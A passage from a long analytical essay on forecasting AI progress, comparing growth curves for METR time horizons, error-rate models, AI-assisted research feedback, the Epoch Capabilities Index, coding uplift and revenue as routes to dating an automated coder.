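Ord did not claim that the constant failure rate was exact. He fitted it to METR's 2025 results by eye and found that it did about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. He also noticed that it did not fit people's results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours under a constant rate, but their success rate there was above 20%. This may be because people recover from mistakes better than AI models do. It could also be because METR's contractors differed in ability, since the weaker ones fail early and mostly the stronger ones remain at long lengths.

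Later work appeared to favour a falling error rate for AI systems too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton fitted a curve whose shape parameter is 1 when the error rate is constant and below 1 when the rate falls during a task. Hamilton estimated this parameter at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' error rates fall as a task goes on.

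A declining error rate makes the horizon infinite only if the chances of error over an endless task add up to a small enough total. The same condition decides whether shrinking doublings produce a singularity. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a fatal error on the first day. If the chance halves every day after that, the probability of never failing is about 81%, so the 80% horizon is infinite. If the chance is instead 10% divided by the day number (5% on day two, 3.3% on day three), the probability of success falls below 80% on day five and approaches zero. It also approaches zero on Hamilton's curves, so every horizon on them is finite.

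Zhao also shows that the decline in error rates may not be real. METR compares different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Even if the error rate were constant within each task, models would fail the hard tasks early, which would flatten the success curve and make the average rate seem to decline. We cannot tell this apart from a real decline using a success curve like METR's.

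Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the error rate changes over the course of a task. If the rate is constant, the chance of succeeding twice on a task equals the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. Zhao therefore compares the curve for two successes with the curve for one. The curves are exactly one doubling of task length apart if the error rate is constant within tasks, further apart if it falls, and closer together if it rises.

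In METR's data, no model had a 95% interval for the gap that was entirely above one doubling. For the five frontier models on the original task suite, the intervals from separate batches of runs were all below one, which suggests that the error rate rises during a task. On the larger suite, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's test assumes that the separate runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which the data cannot confirm. A gap of less than one doubling could also mean that human time predicts difficulty only loosely, so that a model nearly always solves some tasks of a given length and nearly always fails others.

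Given these results, there is no firm evidence for the declining error rate in current systems. The results do not rule it out in future systems, and Lifland's argument is about AI that is much better than people at noticing and correcting mistakes.

### Whether long tasks need fewer new skills

In his second argument, about the path to very long horizons, Lifland describes a project of months or years as a repeated loop. The worker divides the project into subtasks and attempts one. If the attempt succeeds, the worker moves to the next subtask, and if it fails, the worker tries again or revises the plan. Doing this well takes planning, a sense of which directions are promising, and the ability to divide up work and notice mistakes. Lifland calls these *long-horizon agency* skills and contrasts them with specialised knowledge, such as knowing a particular programming library.

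On his account, an AI gets from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly by acquiring specialised knowledge, one piece at a time, but from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly by getting slightly better at the loop. An improvement in the loop helps on many different projects, and repeatedly within each one. The later doubling should therefore take less additional effective compute, which gives a doubling factor below 1.

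The skills argument gives a reason for growth to accelerate before horizons become enormous, which the infinite-horizon argument does not. It is also much less precise, and Lifland told AXRP that he had struggled to state it in a formally sound way. It also depends partly on the infinite-horizon argument. In the AI Futures Project response, Lifland expects later doublings to need less compute partly because they must eventually do so if horizons become infinite. Someone who rejects infinite horizons has to judge the skills argument without that support.

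Some evidence suggests that error correction improves as a general skill. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by two models and sorted them by cause. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. Failures from poor planning or poor choice of tools rose from 4 to 6, and cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. The comparison suggests that error correction, one of the skills Lifland names, improved across many tasks, but it cannot show whether the improvement made the next doubling easier.

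#### The jump from a week to a year

The AI 2027 write-up put numbers on this claim, suggesting that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal checked the arithmetic and found it consistent with the model. Each jump is roughly six doublings, so if every doubling is 10% easier than the one before, the second jump is about 53% (0.9^6) as hard as the first.

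titotal doubts the claim itself, even for people. An amateur might finish a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a one-year job calls for someone with years of experience. On this view, the longer job needs additional knowledge as well as more planning, and the later doublings are not obviously easier. Lifland's reply would have to be that much of what experience provides is the general ability to run a long project. That is possible, but neither side has measured it. titotal suggested that the forecasters look for an actual metric of how much harder one jump is than another.

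The same doubt is stronger for language models, because they learn from very large numbers of examples. The internet has far more tutorials and worked solutions for short tasks than for long ones, so the data become scarcer as horizons grow. The write-up acknowledged that the human pattern might not transfer to AI, because AI systems had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. It also acknowledged that each longer horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of that length.

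AI companies can create some of the missing experience by having models practise. According to Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo's early case for short timelines was that AI systems were already very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, and that companies had not yet scaled up training for it. A few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. However, practice on long tasks takes a lot of time and compute. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person needs about five weeks to attempt a one-year task once, and each doubling of task length doubles the time and compute needed per attempt. Later doublings could therefore need more compute than earlier ones if models must practise at every new length. Lifland assumes instead that models can learn to plan and correct errors on week-long projects and then apply those skills to year-long ones, which would make the shortage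 of long examples matter much less.

The closest existing measurement, Fithian's analysis of METR's results, covers much shorter tasks. It found that going from 30 minutes to five hours is harder for AI systems than going from three minutes to 30. The skills argument predicts the opposite if it applies at every length, but Lifland does not claim that it applies equally at every length. Based on his experience of coding, he expects substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between weeks and months, because a four-month project seems to him to need much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, whereas a four-hour task differs less from a one-hour task. The shrinking-doublings curve makes every doubling easier by the same percentage, and he acknowledges that this is more acceleration at short horizons than he intuitively expects. Few of METR's January 2026 tasks take people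 longer than a working day, so those results provide almost no evidence about the range where he expects the change.

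## Growth in calendar time, in compute, and with AI doing the research

Lifland's arguments for a doubling factor below 1 are about effective compute, but the dates in a forecast also depend on how fast effective compute grows. A horizon that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute curves upwards over calendar time if AI speeds up research, and downwards if companies add compute more slowly.

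### From effective compute to dates

The conversion is a division:

horizon doublings per year = (orders of magnitude of effective compute added per year) / (orders of magnitude needed per doubling)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A doubling factor below 1 shrinks the denominator as horizons grow, while AI help with research and slower spending on chips change the numerator.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put recent growth in effective compute at roughly tenfold a year. They assume that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software, in which they include algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model. Suppose the time horizon doubles with each third of an order of magnitude of effective compute. Tenfold annual growth then gives a doubling time of four months. The table shows how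 the doubling time changes when growth from either source changes.

| Case | From compute (orders of magnitude a year) | From software | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 months |
| AI doubles the pace of software progress | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 months |
| Compute growth halves | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.3 months |
| Both of these changes | 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.2 months |
| Compute growth halves and software slows with it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8.0 months |

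Each row describes a plain exponential. The curve bends only while conditions move from one row to another, so a single jump in AI's help changes the growth rate once, while help that keeps increasing keeps bending the curve upward. An AI research multiplier of 2 shortens the doubling time by a third rather than half, because it doesn't speed up the growth that comes from extra chips.

### When compute growth slows

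The last row is close to the model that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software efficiency S follows a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ / S^φ

R is the research input and a is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, to account for duplicated effort when more research happens at the same time. The exponent φ is above zero, so each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

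Whitfill and colleagues define R as a company's experimental compute. If R grows at a steady rate, S eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as R, because its growth rate settles where R^λ and S^φ grow equally fast. If training compute and experimental compute also grow together, compute growth determines both sources of effective compute, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute.

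This proportionality holds only if the horizon is a power of effective compute. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A fit with a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Doubling the compute raised the horizon by about 37%. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

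They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its doublings fall in the slow period. If the shortfall among the largest models is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

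The projected dates are now out of date because they start from the trend to 2025, and horizons have since risen faster. If horizons grow from the 16 hours of May 2026 at any of METR's three doubling times, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% success by about early 2028, before most of the projected slowdown. The mechanism behind the slowdown still matters for higher thresholds, such as ten years of work.

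A larger limitation is that the model rules out runaway software progress by assumption. R does not include researchers, so adding a million AI researchers would not change the model's results. Including human researchers in R hardly affects the result (halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%), but only because the number of people grows slowly, and the number of AI researchers could grow much faster.

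### The research multiplier in the AI 2027 model

The AI 2027 model made nearly the opposite assumption. It first used a curve to estimate how much progress was needed to reach a superhuman coder, measured in months at the 2024 pace. It then reduced the calendar time needed for each of those months of progress as AI took over more of the research. Lifland's central values for the AI research multiplier were about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived.

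The model applied this multiplier to every curve, including the one labelled exponential in its write-up. If the multiplier speeds up all progress, a horizon that doubles with every 4.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace doubles every 4.1 calendar months at the start and every 16 days at the end. If each doubling also takes less progress than the last, the two accelerations multiply. titotal called the "exponential" label misleading, and the forecasters later added a note that the curve was exponential only before AI's help with research.

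The path of the multiplier between its two end points contained an error. Let s be the fraction of the required progress already made. The published code used

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^s

which gives 3.06 halfway. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, the speed-up itself, because he thought that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% was about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. That gives

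multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × 75^s

and a value of 1.87 halfway. The end points are the same, but the code had AI helping much more in the years between.

Reaching the superhuman coder required about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If the multiplier speeds up all of that progress, it takes roughly 23 calendar months with the published formula and 32 with the intended one. In the project's full simulation, correcting the formula moved the median date nine months later.

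titotal found a symptom of the error by running the model backwards. The published formula falls below 1 about three months of progress before the start, and a multiplier below 1 means that AI tools were slowing research down. The intended formula approaches 1 and never crosses it.

Even with the interpolation corrected, the model still assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the innovation equation, a one-off doubling of R speeds up growth only temporarily, because S^φ rises until it offsets the gain. With λ/φ at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use, software ends up about 1.9 times better than it would have been and then grows at its old rate. Growth stays faster only if AI's contribution keeps rising.

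### Compute and labour as inputs

The AI Futures Model calculates the multiplier's path instead of taking it as an input. It starts from projections of the leading company's compute and human workforce. Coding labour, experimental compute and *research taste* (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) together produce software progress, with diminishing returns. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute. As it rises, AI does more of the coding and its research taste improves. A shortage of compute for experiments can hold down the speed-up from AI however much AI labour is available.

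This change mattered more than any change to the horizon curve. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth in both models, the superhuman coder arrives about five years later in the new model than in the old one. He attributes about two of those years to AI helping less before coding is fully automated, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to the need for experimental compute. About one year comes from other parameters, mostly time horizon parameters.

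### The feedback condition

The feedback loop has two parts, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it: AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. In the simplest case AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and the innovation equation becomes

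growth rate of S = a × S^(λ − φ)

Each doubling of S multiplies research output by 2^λ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^φ, so each doubling takes 2^(φ − λ) times as long as the one before. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than φ, stays constant if they are equal (exponential growth), and falls if φ is larger. This is the shrinking-doublings curve with d = 2^(φ − λ). The feedback equation therefore gives a reason to use that curve for software efficiency, but not for the time horizon.

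Experiments also need chips, and better software does not increase the supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by raising AI labour to a power α below 1, so the condition for doublings to get shorter becomes λα > φ. With their central values of λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, and a ratio λα/φ of 1.2, the doubling factor is 0.966, so each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. Their range for the ratio, 0.4 to 3.6, gives doubling factors from 1.37 to 0.86.

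Davidson and Houlden reached their central ratio of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, meaning that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of research input. They doubled this estimate because better training also makes models more capable, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps end at about 0.6, and growth slows down. So whether growth speeds up depends on a judgement about how many extra copies of the old model a more capable one is worth.

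Even where the condition is met, Davidson and Houlden expect it to fail eventually. They assume that the ratio falls steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its starting level. A ratio that starts at 1.2 would drop below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after 1 to 2.7 orders of magnitude of improvement.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

These calculations begin with AI that has replaced every researcher, but a forecast of automated coding depends on the years before that. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the current strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate with no growth in people or compute, each extra point on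 the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains in engineers' productivity, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own but is getting stronger.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Dividing 9% by 15% gives a loop strength of about 0.6. In the innovation equation, research input grows partly from outside (more people and chips) and partly from the software's own improvement. If the strength stays at 0.6, software growth eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the rate that the outside growth would produce alone. While the growth rate is rising to that level, growth is superexponential in calendar time, even though the loop never sustains itself. An upward bend in the time horizon therefore doesn't by itself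 show that the loop has passed the 15% threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could pass the threshold and then fall back below it. AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others. If training requires two steps and AI reduces the compute needed for only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the compute used. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A low-level program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. The result would be a temporary growth spurt, and a superexponential curve fitted to it would wrongly project that growth would keep accelerating.

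Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks further ahead and divides the loop into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks.

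Tadepalli expresses each as a return, with 1 as the threshold. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of simulations overall, but in 0% of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The capability estimate uses METR's time-horizon trend, so it does not independently support a forecast that extends the same trend. The model also leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, which could stop the acceleration even when both conditions hold.

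| Estimate | Stage it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | The present, with partial automation | 9% gain per index point, where 15% is needed |
| Tadepalli | The long run, as AI takes over more tasks | Acceleration in 49% of simulations |
| Davidson and Houlden | Just after full automation | About 60% chance of acceleration |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | After full automation, from better research taste alone | Acceleration in 38% of simulations |

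The three forward-looking estimates fall on both sides of one half. They rely partly on the same scarce data on past software progress, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The first row is the most relevant to the date of an automated coder, because that milestone comes before full automation of research.

### Four phases and one formula

In the feedback equation, AI contributes to its successor immediately, but designing, training and testing a new model takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one round of this feedback the *generation time*. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each generation adds. A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum. Ord thinks this is very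 unlikely because training runs and chip production have some minimum length.

He suggests that an intelligence explosion might pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of it, the generation time falls, and growth is superexponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. If each generation still improves on the last by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, but much faster.
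4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

No single formula from the earlier table of curves covers all four phases. An exponential that fits the first phase misses the second. The shrinking-doublings curve can fit the second phase, but it then goes to infinity, while the real curve straightens. Ord adds that this fit fails before the second phase ends, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly as it nears its new level.

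Whether this spoils a forecast depends on how far below the threshold the horizon is when the doubling time reaches its floor. For example, a curve might start at a horizon of 16 hours, with a first doubling of four months and d = 0.9. Without a floor, the horizon reaches ten years of work after 26.5 months and infinity after 40. With a floor of two months, growth becomes exponential after 20 months, at about 1,500 hours, and the horizon reaches ten years of work after 27.4 months, less than a month later than without a floor. With a floor of three months, it takes about 33 months. For a threshold of 1,000 years, the two-month floor delays the crossing by over seven months. At month 40, when the horizon would be infinite without a floor, it is still a little under 800 years of work.

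Measurements from the second phase cannot determine what comes next. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continues, the curve is log-quadratic and has no singularity, though a reader of the economics papers might take it for hyperbolic growth. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), even known parameters give a range of dates, because the model keeps the average behaviour of the feedback equation but has improvements arrive one at a time at random moments.

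### Counting the same acceleration twice

A forecaster who adds AI's help to a measured trend may count some of that help twice, because the trend may already include it. Suppose the AI research multiplier was 1.1 while METR was measuring the doubling time. If the multiplier later reaches 2.2, research runs twice as fast as during the measurement, not 2.2 times as fast. The right divisor for the doubling time is the future multiplier divided by the multiplier at the time of measurement.

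The correction is small for data up to 2025. METR's doubling time since 2024 is shorter than its doubling time since 2019 by a factor of 2.2. Lifland and his colleagues put the multiplier at about 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. Even a multiplier of 1.3, acting on the half of progress that comes from software, would speed up total progress by only 15%, so most of the acceleration must have had other causes. Kokotajlo suggests it came from the rapid growth since 2024 in reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. He expects that growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute.

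The correction is much larger for trends measured in late 2026, if METR is right about the doubled pace at Anthropic. A doubling time from that period already includes the speed-up, so halving it would count the speed-up twice.

Forecasters can make the same mistake with the doubling factor. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes two doublings of software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's central values then give the horizon a doubling factor of 0.966², or 0.93, from feedback alone. titotal's fit to METR's data by date gave 0.916. A forecaster who treats a factor fitted by date as a factor for effective compute, and also simulates AI doing the research, counts any feedback in the data twice.

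One remedy is to use a single parameter for both effects. The AI Futures Project did this in its chart of the AI 2027 scenario, where it intended each doubling to take 15% less time than the last, instead of 10%, as a crude allowance for AI's help with research. The other is to fit the horizon directly against effective compute, but that requires knowing how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for all software progress combined, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year. At the higher rate, the same past doublings of the horizon correspond to nearly twice as many orders of magnitude of software progress, so uncertainty about effective compute makes the fitted curve uncertain too.

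## How the choice of capability measure changes the curve

The shape of a growth curve depends on how capability is measured. Any measure that keeps rising can be rescaled to make its curve straight, as a logarithmic scale does for an exponential, or to make it bend upwards. "Superexponential" therefore describes how a particular measure grows, and the same progress can look steady on another.

Rescaling keeps all AI systems in the same order, and it leaves the date of a milestone unchanged if the forecaster rescales the threshold too. However, extending a straight line on one scale will give a different date from extending a straight line on another.

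### Steady progress that looks like a singularity

Suppose that an underlying ability x rises by 15 units a year and determines the time horizon:

H = H0 × (1 − x/x*)^(−q)

This is the shrinking-doublings curve with ability in place of time, so the horizon becomes infinite when ability reaches x*. The table uses H0 = 16 hours, x* = 50 and q = 6.58. With these values, the first doubling takes five units of ability, and each later doubling takes 10% fewer units than the one before.

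| Months from start | Ability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 hours |
| 8 | 10 | 69 hours |
| 16 | 20 | 460 hours |
| 24 | 30 | 3.3 years of work |
| 32 | 40 | 320 years of work |
| 40 | 50 | Infinite |

Ability rises by ten units every eight months throughout. Nothing special happens to it in month 40, and it can go on to 60 or 70, although the time horizon can no longer register the improvement. Solving the formula for x turns the horizons back into a straight line:

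x = x* × [1 − (H/H0)^(−1/q)]

Real time horizons raise the same problem of scale. The increase from Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) is larger than all earlier progress when measured in minutes, but it is a little over one doubling. Few people would say that one release added more ability than the whole earlier history of AI, so minutes are a poor unit for ability, though it doesn't follow that doublings are the right one.

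### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. For each benchmark in the index, Epoch fits an S-curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores. METR's success formula has the same structure, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from which models do well. Because the structure is the same, a fixed gain on the index should correspond roughly to a doubling of the horizon rather than to a fixed number of extra hours.

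The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this even spacing comes from the assumed S-curve. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently, so a straight line on the index does not prove that ability is growing steadily.

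The best scores over time lie close to two straight lines that meet around April 2024. The index has risen by about 15 points a year since then, roughly 90% faster than before. Some of this acceleration may come from the benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived at about the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the new tests favour the skills these models gained, the index overstates the change in general ability. METR's suite also moves from single-step tasks to longer ones over the same range of models, so its faster recent trend is not fully independent evidence of an acceleration.

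A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the index is more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon, because the index uses more data of more varied kinds. The drawback is that readers who don't know the index's scale can't interpret a score of 160.

### Converting index points into time horizons

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double every four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days for the trend since 2023.

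The conversion also roughly matches later results. GPT-5 has an index score of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used 161 as the current score. By this conversion, 11 more points double the horizon 2.2 times, which would bring it to about 16 hours. METR reported about the same horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in May. This check is loose, because METR's measurements are unreliable above about 16 hours and Epoch's scores shift as it adds models and benchmarks.

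The AI Futures Project models the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each order of magnitude adds about 15 points. Lifland expects this relationship to stay linear until the index eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence, though the index could rise faster over time if AI speeds up research. He also expects the time horizon to grow superexponentially in effective compute. Both relationships can hold only if each doubling of the horizon takes fewer index points than the last.

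If x in the earlier example stands for index points above 161, going from 16 hours to ten years of work at a fixed five points per doubling takes 51 points, or 41 months at the current pace. If each doubling takes 10% fewer points than the last, it takes 33 points, or 26.5 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at a score of 211. Forecasters who disagree about the curve are then disagreeing about how index points convert to time horizons. In principle, they could settle this by checking whether the number of points per doubling falls, but they would need reliable measurements of horizons well above 16 hours.

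Forecasters who use effective compute still have to choose a capability measure. As the AI Futures Project points out, software efficiency means needing less training compute for *equal capability*, so calculating it requires some measure of capability. Stretching that measure's scale would not change which models count as equally capable, but replacing its tests with different ones could.

### Comparing AI with human reliability

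*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than people, instead of the length at which it reaches a fixed success rate. The paper argues that people also fail more often on longer tasks. The curve that METR fitted to its contractors' results implies about 3% success on month-long tasks, so it is unclear why an AI should need 50% or 80% to count as human-level.

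To compare the two, write the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a − b × log2(t) for the AI and A − B × log2(t) for people. The constants a and A measure reliability on very short tasks, and b and B measure how fast reliability falls with each doubling of task length. The two curves cross where

log2(t) = (a − A)/(b − B)

If the AI is more reliable than people on short tasks, this crossing point moves to infinity as b falls to B. The AI's success rate can still decline with task length, but no faster than people's. The 50% horizon, at log2(t) = a/b, becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, so the human-relative measure can reach infinity much sooner.

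The human-relative horizon has grown much faster than the 50% horizon, doubling every 1.9 months rather than every 6.8 over the same period. The author compared exponential and hyperbolic fits using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. The hyperbola received 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon but only 45% for the 50% horizon. The author left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the fit and warns that this result depends heavily on which models are included.

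In the hyperbolic fit, AI overtakes METR's contractors at every task length in September 2026. METR has doubts about the contractors' results because it did not give them strong enough incentives to finish long tasks, so the author also tried stronger hypothetical baselines. Raising the contractors' fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50% moved the date to December 2026, and raising it to 80% moved it to April 2027. Extending the noisy trend in b alone gave a date of about 2029.

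The result for Claude Opus 4.5 then showed how unstable the measure is near its singularity. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or nearly four million years of full-time work, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The figure is so large because the formula divides by a number close to zero when b is 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people. If b had been 0.45 with the same 50% horizon, the human-relative horizon would have been about 1,700 hours. At 444 billion minutes, the fitted curves give both people and the AI a success rate of around five in a million. With the stronger baseline of 50% success at 16 hours, the horizon of Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

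One commenter suspected that the enormous value came from unusually poor results on short tasks. Failing more short tasks flattens a model's success curve and can lengthen its human-relative horizon, which is a serious weakness of the measure. Opus 4.5 had a somewhat lower *a* than earlier models. Another objection was that *b* had no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The author replied that *b* had improved significantly among OpenAI's models, but conceded that the trend across all companies became significant only when Opus 4.5 was included.

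The author claims only that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's contractors, not that it was better than properly motivated engineers, so an infinite horizon on this measure does not mean that a model is an automated coder. With a better human baseline, the measure could become a useful milestone, since beating people at every task length is a clearer target than reaching a horizon of some chosen number of months. At present, finite values depend too much on the baseline to be very informative.

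### Coding uplift

Lifland told AXRP that forecasters disagree wildly about how capable an automated coder must be, which is a second major weakness of the time horizon, besides the need to judge the curve's shape. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other measures to its model so that it would depend less on both judgements.

The project prefers *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

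The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought selection had biased the result downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave an average of 4. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's survey figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. However, the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

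The next table changes one assumption at a time in this simple calculation.

| Assumption | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Milestone is at an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 18 |

Raising the uplift milestone from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. For the time horizon, moving the threshold from 1.5 months of work to ten years adds 25 months at four months per doubling. The curve's shape also matters less for uplift, because only about four doublings remain and the 10% shrinkage in doubling time has little time to accumulate. The main weakness of uplift as a measure is that companies can estimate its present value only roughly.

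A reader of the August post objected that even an enormous speed-up of human programmers would not show that AI could work without them. The full model partly addresses this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-curve as capability rises. The forecasters supply today's speed-up and its doubling time, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI can do every task. The speed-up then grows roughly exponentially at first, and faster as capability approaches that level.

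### Revenue

The other new measure is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The project fits revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch index, with revenue having grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first had an automated coder, and convert that figure into an index score and a date. One sign suggested in a comment on the project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was coding revenue on course to exceed the combined income of all software engineers.

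Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on the share of computing power a company devotes to serving customers. Growth rates differ between companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, while OpenAI's roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow and uses a current rate of five to seven times a year, or a doubling every four to five months.

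The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift values. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods use the same projections of compute and AI-assisted research. If effective compute grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early.

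## What the data can tell about the shape

METR's time-horizon data go back to 2019, and analysts have fitted most of the candidate curves to them. The fitted curves are close together over the period covered by the data but diverge enormously when extended into the future. Results from models released since early 2025 have ruled out some of these curves, but they have not settled whether growth is a fast exponential or the growth rate is still rising.

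### Two parameters or three

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the horizons of their 12 frontier models. The linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly, while the exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.96). Because the exponential's two parameters already fitted so few models this well, the researchers expected a third parameter to fit noise more than it improved the forecast.

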